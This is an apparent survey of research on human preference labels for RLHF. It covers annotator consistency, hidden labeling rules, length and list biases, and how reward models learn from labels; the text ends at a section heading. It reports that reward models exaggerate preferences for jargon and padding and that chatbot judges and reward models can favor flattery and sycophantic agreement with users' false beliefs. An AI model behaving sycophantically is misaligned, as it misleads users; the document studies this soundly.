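In the earlier team, 60% of annotators always choose the shorter output and 40% always choose the one with sources. When a short output without sources competes with a long one that has them, two annotators drawn at random agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, but each annotator repeats their own label every time, an excess of 48 percentage points. If every annotator instead picked one of the two rules at random for each comparison, with the same 60/40 odds, the anonymous labels would look the same, but annotators would agree with themselves only 52% of the time, as often as they agree with each other.

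An excess of repeat agreement over agreement between annotators doesn't prove that anyone follows a rule. Annotators also differ in a stable way if they weigh everything but care about brevity to different degrees, or if they share a judgment but take different amounts of care. For example, if one annotator picks the better output 90% of the time and another 60%, their repeat agreement averages 67%, while they agree with each other 58% of the time. If everyone follows the same rule without error, both figures are 100% and the excess is zero.

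### Memory and other confounds

The comparison assumes that an annotator's errors on the two occasions are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer may give it again, which raises repeat agreement above agreement between annotators even if everyone shares one judgment.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported repeat agreement. In most of those, annotators saw the repeated items in the same session. Two of the papers varied the interval, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. Fading memory or a gradual change in people's standards could explain this.

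Other problems make the excess too small. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites Krippendorff's warning that repeating items lengthens the work and can make people careless, distracted or less strict. Changing the guidelines between sessions would also lower repeat agreement.

Circumstances can also raise agreement between annotators. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all annotators labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Annotators working at the same time may have talked to each other. The later batches of tweets were also more spread out in time, so other changes during the project could have contributed.

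An annotator who always picks the output on the left will repeat every label if each pair is shown again in the same layout, and reverse every label if the two outputs are swapped.

### Repeat labels in language annotation

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), German speakers fluent in English labeled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labeled them again two to eight weeks later. The analysis covers the 22 participants who passed the attention checks. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 crowdworkers labeled 50 items in each of four other tasks, with two weeks between rounds.

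| Task | Repeat agreement | Inter-annotator agreement | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 74.5% | 64.2% | 10.3 |
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |

In all five tasks, annotators disagreed with each other more than with their own earlier answers, so a single shared judgment with random errors doesn't fit. But their inconsistency with themselves was larger than this excess. In the hate speech study, they differed from each other on 35.8% of labels and from their own earlier answers on 25.5%, so self-inconsistency accounts for about 70% of the disagreement between people.

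That share may be different for ordinary data, at least in the four later tasks, because Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose items that had divided earlier annotators. If annotators remembered their first answers, they would have contradicted them less often, making the measured share too low. But memory doesn't seem to have influenced the hate speech labels much. The second time, annotators saw half of the texts in the other language, and they were slightly more consistent on those (76.9%) than on texts in the same language (72.3%).

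The largest excess came from judging whether one statement follows from another, a task researchers usually consider objective. People might differ in how certain they think an inference must be. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), which asked annotators to explain their answers on this task, found that they often disagreed because they were judging the truth of different things. In about 13% of the data, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who gave the same type of explanation were very likely to choose the same label.

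Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed diagnosing each item by how well annotators agree with each other and with their own earlier labels. High agreement with their own labels but low agreement with each other would indicate differing perspectives, while low agreement of both kinds would indicate an ambiguous or difficult item. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers' own agreement was poor, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Their classifications didn't significantly predict either kind of agreement among annotators, so repeated labels can show that a judgment is unstable without showing why.

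Unstable labels can still follow a pattern. In Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, an expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labeled the function of each, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where episodes began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels, although the expert had written the categories. In two of the myths, the same function often started one step earlier or later, which kappa counts as disagreement. The study covered a single reader doing an unusually interpretive task, but it shows why low repeat agreement doesn't prove random guessing.

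### A retest with chatbot answers

A small retest from October 2026 used the kind of comparison that reward models learn from. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

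| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

An annotator who favors one response and picks it 80% of the time, independently each time, would repeat 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of their choices. By the same calculation, the repeat rates for "much better" and "slightly better" correspond to picking the favored response about 85% and 71% of the time. That fits the usual assumption that people are more consistent when the difference between responses is larger. But this gap could easily arise by chance in 75 comparisons by ten people.

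The calculation also treats every changed answer as a reversal. Participants could answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been from a preference to a tie.

The retest can't measure stable differences between people, because each participant judged answers to their own questions and nobody else labeled the same pairs. To calculate an excess, a developer would need several annotators to judge the same pairs twice.

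### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several labels for each pair of chatbot responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all their answers were ties or slight preferences. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2.

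The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause, and the table omits the least common causes.

| Apparent source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
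| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Length is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. Annotators as a group tend to prefer longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. A team in which some people pick the longer response and others pick the shorter one would disagree in this way.

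Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator errors. Their evidence shows that reasonable people could disagree about these pairs, but not that the annotators held stable preferences. The same person might want a detailed answer on Monday and a short one on Thursday. In the studies with repeated labels, much of the disagreement came from annotators changing their own answers, though the tasks were different. Zhang and colleagues also inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, without asking the annotators.

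Reward models trained on these datasets produced similar score gaps on diverging pairs and on pairs where people agreed, even when the researchers trained on every label instead of the majority's choice. The models also tended to favor one response when most annotators saw a tie. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its preferred response an average win probability of 66% on such pairs, compared with 79% where annotators clearly agreed. Training on every label reduced these figures to 58% and 67%.

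### Does the annotator have a preference at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should ask whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to choose something.
- A constructed preference is a view formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording might produce a different answer.
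- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the process, such as inattention or confusion about the scale.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's real values or tastes, though it may still be somewhat unsettled.

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and fixing the process that produces artifacts. A developer can identify these responses by repeating an item, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or comparing an annotator's answers across related items.

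An annotator with a simple rule can do very well on such tests.

| Annotator | Same choice when the pair repeats? | Same choice in reverse order? | Same choice after rewording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |
| Always picks the left output | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rejects outputs containing a certain word | Yes | Yes | Only if the word remains |
| Always picks the shorter output | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it stays shorter |
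| Weighs everything, with some error | Usually | Usually | Usually |

An annotator who looks only at length appears more reliable than one who weighs everything. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of consistency tests, which don't reveal when people interpret a word like "helpful" differently but apply their own interpretations consistently.

#### Identical exchanges with different ratings

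The researchers applied the tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The researchers found 683 pairs in which the same person rated similar material, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). Many of these differences may have been reasonable, since only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same response. The strictest comparison, with identical prompts and responses from the same chatbot, left 44 cases.

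Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer might seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another. In one of the artifacts, the same person scored a response that merely repeated the user's words at both 47 and 1.

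These classifications depend on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, partly because of how they defined the category. Some identical exchanges may also have followed different conversations, and a cheerful reply to a thank-you might deserve a lower score after bad advice than after good advice.

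#### Different wording for the same request

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. No one rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked at seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs, they considered the two prompts equivalent. Ratings in these pairs were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the other four pairs, where one prompt was clearly worse, 7.9% of the ratings put the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

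One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference, but an annotator with a rule about prompts that mention alarms would give the same two ratings every time. Rewording an item can therefore expose a rule about surface features that repeating the item would miss.

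### Does a consistency filter favor simple rules?

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what would happen if a developer removed inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms. They used a different measure, based on prompt themes such as privacy and self-harm. They divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in an equally large random set of that person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means the person's ratings vary much less within a theme than across themes, and a ratio near 1 means they vary about as much.

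The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing the higher-ratio half flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation with panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did, compared with panels drawn from everyone.

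This measure does favor simple rules. Suppose two people each rate five prompts about weapons and five about privacy.

| Annotator | Weapons | Privacy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates by topic alone | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 |
| Considers each request | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | About 1 |

The second annotator may be distinguishing a history question about weapons from instructions for building them. The researchers take a ratio of about 1 to suggest weak or absent preferences, so this annotator would look unreliable, while the one who considers only the topic would look perfectly consistent.

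This could also explain part of the difference in severity. Ghafouri and colleagues report a correlation of −0.65 between a person's ratio and their average harm rating, and infer that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. But people who give a high rating to anything on a dangerous topic would have both low ratios and high averages. The data don't show which explanation is right. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

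Filters based on repeated labels have a milder version of the problem. They remove people who answer at random, but they also favor someone who always picks the longer answer over someone who struggles with close comparisons. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores annotators by combining their agreement with their own earlier labels and their average agreement with others. An annotator who uses the team's most common shortcut would score well on both measures. Replacing people with a language model can have a similar effect. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), a model repeated its judgments of research papers more reliably than people did, but the researchers warn that this doesn't make it more accurate.

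Repeating items is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who answers at random, but they give only a rough estimate of an annotator's consistency. An annotator whose true repeat agreement is 80% could easily score 70% or 90%.

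### When everyone takes the same shortcut

Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. Annotators who always pick the longer answer agree perfectly with each other, for a kappa of 1, and with their own earlier labels, and 70% of their labels are right. On another team, each person weighs both answers and independently picks the better one 85% of the time. Their labels are more accurate, but any two of them agree on only 74.5% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.49.

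Annotators tend to agree more about features they can see at a glance. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar the two chatbot answers in each pair were. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form, such as layout and style, but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Carelessness about meaning doesn't seem to explain the difference. When pairs reappeared later in the session with the order reversed, annotators repeated their exact rating for meaning in 19 of 24 cases and for form in 18 of 24, though they may have remembered some of their earlier ratings of both.

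Form may also have influenced annotators' ratings of overall similarity. The researchers edited three pairs of answers with different meanings so that both answers in each pair had the same kinds of headings, bullet points, openings and closings. Annotators rated these pairs lower for similarity of meaning than ordinary pairs with little in common, but rated them the same or slightly higher on average for overall similarity. With only three such pairs, this evidence is suggestive at most, and judging similarity isn't the same as choosing the better answer.

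Better instructions can raise agreement, as detailed guidelines did for hate speech. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), rewritten instructions raised the share of unanimous judgments about correctness from 61% to 75%. Annotators might have understood the task better, or learned to rely on the same easily visible feature. A developer could find out by adding pairs in which that feature points to the wrong answer, such as a long answer with a serious error and a short correct one. If annotators still agree but choose the long answer, they are all relying on length.

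## Annotators' rules in preference datasets and trained models

Most preference datasets record only a prompt, two outputs and which one the annotator preferred. Researchers usually can't ask the annotators how they chose, so they look for patterns in the labels. These patterns can show which features, such as length or a refusal, predict a choice, but they are much weaker evidence of how annotators used those features to choose.

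### Finding features without choosing them in advance

A researcher who suspects that annotators favor long answers can check by counting words. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method for finding features that nobody had thought to look for.

1. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to describe each difference with an average of four features out of a possible 32.
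2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values in the autoencoder.
3. They fit a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes the chance of winning when length stays the same.

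The method first shows which differences a dataset contains, and uses the labels only at the end. If no pair contains dangerous advice, the labels can't show whether annotators would veto it.

The researchers analyzed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table covers five of the datasets. In LMArena, visitors to a website vote between two chatbots' answers. In Community Alignment, annotators choose among four responses that one model wrote to reflect diverse values. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments. The middle columns give example features and the percentage-point change in predicted win rate.

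| Dataset | Wins more often | Wins less often | Share of signal recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refuses the request (−31) | 93% |
| PRISM | Informative answer of several sentences (+44) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14) | 77% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) | 70% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | Brief reply without substance (−12) | 65% |
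| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request (−14) | 30% |

The last column gives the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the improvement achieved by a reward model trained on the full text. The average is 67%. The low figure for HH-RLHF may mean that annotators considered how well a response fit the prompt, which the features mostly leave out. Adding information about the prompt did improve predictions from the embeddings on that dataset.

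The features also resemble the reasons people give. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

But the regression adds up weighted features, so it can't distinguish annotators who weigh everything from annotators who follow rules. The 14-point penalty for going along with a violent or illegal request is far smaller than it would be if every annotator vetoed such responses. Some annotators may still have applied a veto, though, because many of the HH-RLHF labels concern helpfulness and the autoencoder imperfectly detects responses that comply with these requests. The method would probably miss a veto on false statements, because embeddings rarely capture whether a statement is true.

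Movva and colleagues also showed that a reward model can learn a preference from a small number of labels. LMArena voters tended to choose harmful answers over refusals. A reward model trained on their votes picked the safe response in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the researchers reversed the 1,000 labels with the strongest values of the refusal feature, the rate rose to 46.2%, without a clear loss on other tests.

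### Compressing labels into written principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, looked for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce the labels. In constitutional AI, developers write the principles first and a model labels outputs by them. The inverse method works backward:

1. A language model looks at each labeled pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
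2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, choosing a response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The researchers discard principles that rarely apply or that get more labels wrong than right, and keep the best few.

To check the result, they gave the list to a language model and asked it to label new pairs. On the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without a list as with one, so agreement there is little evidence that the list is right. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the "correct" choice was the one people had rejected. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a list and 66% with a list derived from 65 of them. The method can evidently recover a pattern that the language model wouldn't follow by default.

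They also tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 labels. "Select the response that is overly lengthy" matched 52% of the relevant labels in AlpacaEval, 57% in Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and 58% in PRISM. The principle about numbered lists matched 73%, 62% and 72% respectively, but applied to fewer pairs.

Very different groups of annotators could produce a figure of 57%. It would result if 14% always picked the longer response and the rest ignored length, if 57% always picked the longer response and 43% always picked the shorter one, or if everyone weighed many qualities and leaned slightly toward length. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists of principles can explain the same labels equally well, and that the annotators may not have used any of the principles.

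Lists for separate groups can reveal differences that pooling hides. People from one region had rated the model Mistral-7b unusually highly in PRISM, and the lists derived from their choices favored concise answers. Lists for a group from another region often asked for more detail. These explanations are tentative because the first group supplied only 30 pairs and the second 80, and the researchers tested the lists on the same pairs they had used to write them.

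Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena's preference for unsafe answers and tended to find broader principles, such as answering the question directly. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) also turns preference pairs into written criteria, then selects a small set that covers as many different considerations as possible.

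### Which principle wins a conflict?

A list of principles doesn't determine which response is better when two of the principles favor different ones. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied such conflicts using 21 principles, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged which one, if either, better followed each principle.

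The researchers called it a consensus when at least one principle favored a response and none opposed it. When principles favored different responses, the annotator had to decide between them. For each pair of conflicting principles, the researchers counted how often the annotator chose the response each one favored, then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the counts, treating the principles as competitors.

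They applied the method to the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Principles conflicted in only 15% to 20% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, the human labels most often matched the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low.

No principle won all its conflicts in either direction, so the pooled labels contain no sign of an absolute veto, though individual annotators may still have had one. If half the team rejected every cruel response and the other half weighed cruelty against other things, the pooled win rate would fall below 100%. GPT-4o's mistakes would also lower it. Even under a strict lexicographic order, only the top principle would be unbeatable, because the second can lose to the third whenever the first and third favor the same response.

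Where there was a consensus, the human labels went against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary. Some of it may be random error, but an annotator would look just as arbitrary if they followed a rule outside the list of 21 or correctly disagreed with GPT-4o.

The researchers then treated trained models as annotators. The last column below gives the share of principle pairs that a model ranked in a different order from the human labels in HH-RLHF.

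| Annotator | Against consensus | Different order from people |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 28.9% | |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 14.3% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3 chatbot, before RLHF | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3 chatbot, after RLHF | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Mistral chatbot, before RLHF | 8.0% | 39.1% |
| Mistral chatbot, after RLHF | 9.1% | 43.9% |

The reward models learned most of the human order of priorities. They also went against the consensus less often than people did, as models that average out random errors should. Training the chatbots with those reward models didn't bring their priorities closer to people's. However, the researchers asked the chatbots to choose between two responses instead of examining the chatbots' own writing. Llama-3 went against the consensus more often than chance, so it may have been bad at choosing between responses.

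### Inferring a lexicographic rule from choices

Marketing researchers have a more direct method. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) presents an algorithm that finds the lexicographic order of features that contradicts the fewest of one person's choices.

Trying every order is impractical, since 16 yes-or-no features have about 21 trillion orders. But a feature decides only the pairs that tie on every feature ranked above it, so the number of mistakes it adds depends on which features are above it, not on their order. The algorithm therefore has to store only the best order for each set of features. With 16 features there are 65,536 sets, and the search took under two seconds per person on a laptop.

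Suppose an annotator made 23 choices between outputs that each had one merit:

- Ten times, they chose an output within the word limit over an accurate one.
- Ten times, they chose an accurate output over a clear one.
- Three times, they chose a clear output over one within the word limit.

Putting the word limit first contradicts three choices, while starting with accuracy or clarity contradicts ten. The algorithm then considers sets of two. For the word limit and accuracy, putting the word limit first still contradicts only three choices, so the algorithm discards the reverse order, which contradicts 13. Adding clarity last contradicts no more choices. The best order is therefore word limit, accuracy, clarity, which contradicts three of the 23 choices.

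Yee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 339 students' choices of smartphones. It predicted 74.5% of new pairwise comparisons correctly, against 74.3% for the better of two weighted sums. The gap was wider for predicting the favorite from each set of four phones, at 59.7% against 54.9%. Since unequal weights can imitate a lexicographic rule, they also fitted a weighted sum in which no feature could count more than four times as much as another. The lexicographic order predicted pairs better than this restricted sum for 56% of students and worse for 43%.

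No published study appears to have run this algorithm, or a similar one, on people's choices between chatbot answers. Part of the difficulty is that a phone's features are already listed in a table, whereas someone has to extract the features of a text. A student's ranking of all 32 phones also provides 496 pairwise comparisons, far more than most annotators contribute to a public dataset.

These obstacles now seem surmountable. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, some of whom made at least 200 judgments, and an autoencoder or a language model could supply the features. A researcher could then test competing rules on each person's held-out choices. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) provides suitable formulas for a lexicographic rule, a checklist-style count and a weighted sum, all of which allow for noisy choices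 and occasional guesses.

Several lexicographic orders may fit a short record equally well. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) considers every order consistent with a person's stated preferences instead of selecting one. A developer could do the same and trust only the conclusions that hold under all of them.

### Why a feature predicts the label

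Suppose responses with lists win more often than those without. Annotators may be following a rule to choose lists. They may instead value something that accompanies lists, such as good organization. Or they may have only a weak tendency to choose lists, which the reward model exaggerates. Different evidence supports each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Annotators use the feature as a rule | The same people keep choosing it when the response is worse in other ways |
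| The feature stands in for real quality | The preference disappears when only the feature changes |
| The reward model exaggerates a weak tendency | The model favors the feature more strongly than people do on the same pairs |

In Community Alignment, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability had a 34-point lower win rate, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the request, so mentioning sustainability was a proxy for being off topic. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got advice about renting clothes to protect the environment. A reward model could wrongly learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

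In the same dataset, annotators as a group strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Accounting for each person's earlier choices about lists slightly improved predictions of their later ones. Some people therefore have a lasting taste for one format, but they could be weighing it against other qualities. To establish that someone follows a rule, an experimenter would have to add increasingly serious defects to responses in the preferred format and see whether the person ever switches, which none of these studies did.

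*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between people and models. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A second rewrite removed the exaggeration, so both versions had gone through the same process. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The study compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, and three chatbots acting as judges.

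Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. Having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Jargon shows how this can happen. When only one response in a training pair had jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. When the researchers added jargon to an otherwise similar response, people liked the response less than the training data would suggest, but the reward models often preferred it.

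Some of the disagreement comes from counting only which response scores higher. If every person has a 55% chance of preferring a list, a perfectly accurate reward model will score the list slightly higher every time. But a majority of three people will choose it only 57% of the time, so the model and the majority will disagree on 43% of pairs even though the model hasn't exaggerated people's preference. This can't explain the results for jargon and vagueness, where reward models went against the majority more than half the time. Comparing the model's predicted win probabilities with people's actual choice rates would be a fairer test.

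### Length and lists

Singhal and colleagues' *A Long Way to Go*, first released in 2023 and cited by Bharadwaj and colleagues, found correlations between length and labels in preference datasets. The more recent figures of 52% to 58% from Inverse Constitutional AI suggest that the preference for length is modest on average.

In the experiment with rewritten responses, the models preferred the padded version about 60% of the time, and both the reward models and the chatbot judges often disagreed with people about which version was better. People's choices were related to length about as weakly on these pairs as in the training data, which suggests that the models exaggerate how much length matters to people. But the rewriting mostly added redundant phrases, so the experiment tested whether people like padding rather than useful detail.

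Yang and colleagues reversed which of two legal answers was longer. Their experiment can show that length influences people's judgments, but not that anyone judges by length alone.

Annotators more plausibly want list formatting for its own sake. In the reward models' training data, people chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. The preference was stronger when the researchers changed only the formatting, and the reward models' choices differed from people's on only about 15% of these pairs. A reward model that favors lists therefore mostly reproduces what annotators chose, but it can't serve the minority who prefer paragraphs unless it has information about who is asking.

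### Confident answers

Hosking and colleagues, cited by Findeis and colleagues, found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that annotators sometimes favored assertive responses over truthful ones. In their newer analysis, Movva and colleagues found that the effect of a confident tone varies with the dataset.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
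| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

When PRISM's annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, they disliked responses that failed to answer and responses that took a firm side. A rule of always picking the more confident response wouldn't produce both results. Inverse Constitutional AI similarly found that choosing "a definitive stance without nuance" matched 57% of the relevant labels in Chatbot Arena and 49% in PRISM.

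In HH-RLHF, the feature covers both honest uncertainty and evasion. Annotators may have been rejecting unhelpful answers, which is reasonable, but a reward model could learn to penalize any admission of doubt. Movva and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

These measurements don't establish whether annotators still choose confidence over truth. The feature analysis excluded questions with objectively correct answers, and the experiment with rewritten responses didn't vary confidence. A direct test would pair a correct but tentative answer with a wrong but confident one, then swap the tones. An annotator who chooses by tone would pick a different answer after the swap.

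### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) analyzed existing preference data. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), the analysis found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites this finding as evidence that human judgments contribute to sycophancy.

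In the experiment with rewritten responses, by contrast, people chose the flattering version only about half the time, and the reward models chose it at a similar or slightly lower rate. The chatbot judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human annotators with a chatbot could therefore introduce a bias that the people didn't have. These judges are all older than today's leading models, so the rates may have changed. Praising a user's question is also different from endorsing a false belief.

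Shapira and colleagues studied responses to users' false beliefs. For each question, a user suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

The researchers next had a chatbot generate several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. Selecting answers with a reward model thus spreads its preferences to the output, much as training can exploit a veto that the reward model learned as a penalty. The result doesn't show why a reward model favors agreement, which might be because annotators did or because it can't identify the right answer.

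The paper also works out how much training changes the rate of agreement. If p is the original chance of agreeing, the change is

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/τ) over agreeing and correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. Suppose every agreeing response scores one point higher and τ = 1. A chatbot that originally agreed 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time, while one that originally agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. A small bias in the labels matters most when the chatbot is already undecided.

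A reward model can fail to favor agreement on average even when annotators prefer it in most comparisons. When Bradley-Terry scores fit the labels and the drift penalty is strong, whether training increases or decreases agreement depends on the average log-odds of agreement beating correction. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because agreeing there would endorse a dangerous mistake. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so corrections get the higher average score because the few near-unanimous rejections of agreement outweigh the many mild preferences for it.

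Annotators might favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same mistaken belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes should matter more when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses, but they haven't tested this. Anthropic's annotators did both jobs for HH-RLHF. A developer could give the same pairs to other annotators who know the correct answer. If these annotators don't favor agreement, the original ones probably chose what they believed to be true.

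## Learning methods that allow for annotators' rules

Besides training annotators to label the way the formula assumes, a developer can change how the learning method treats their labels. The method can give some labels less weight, fit a separate model to each annotator, or avoid reducing preferences to a single score. The developer can also write the rules into the reward, so annotators no longer have to combine them.

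### Lowering the reliability of suspect labels

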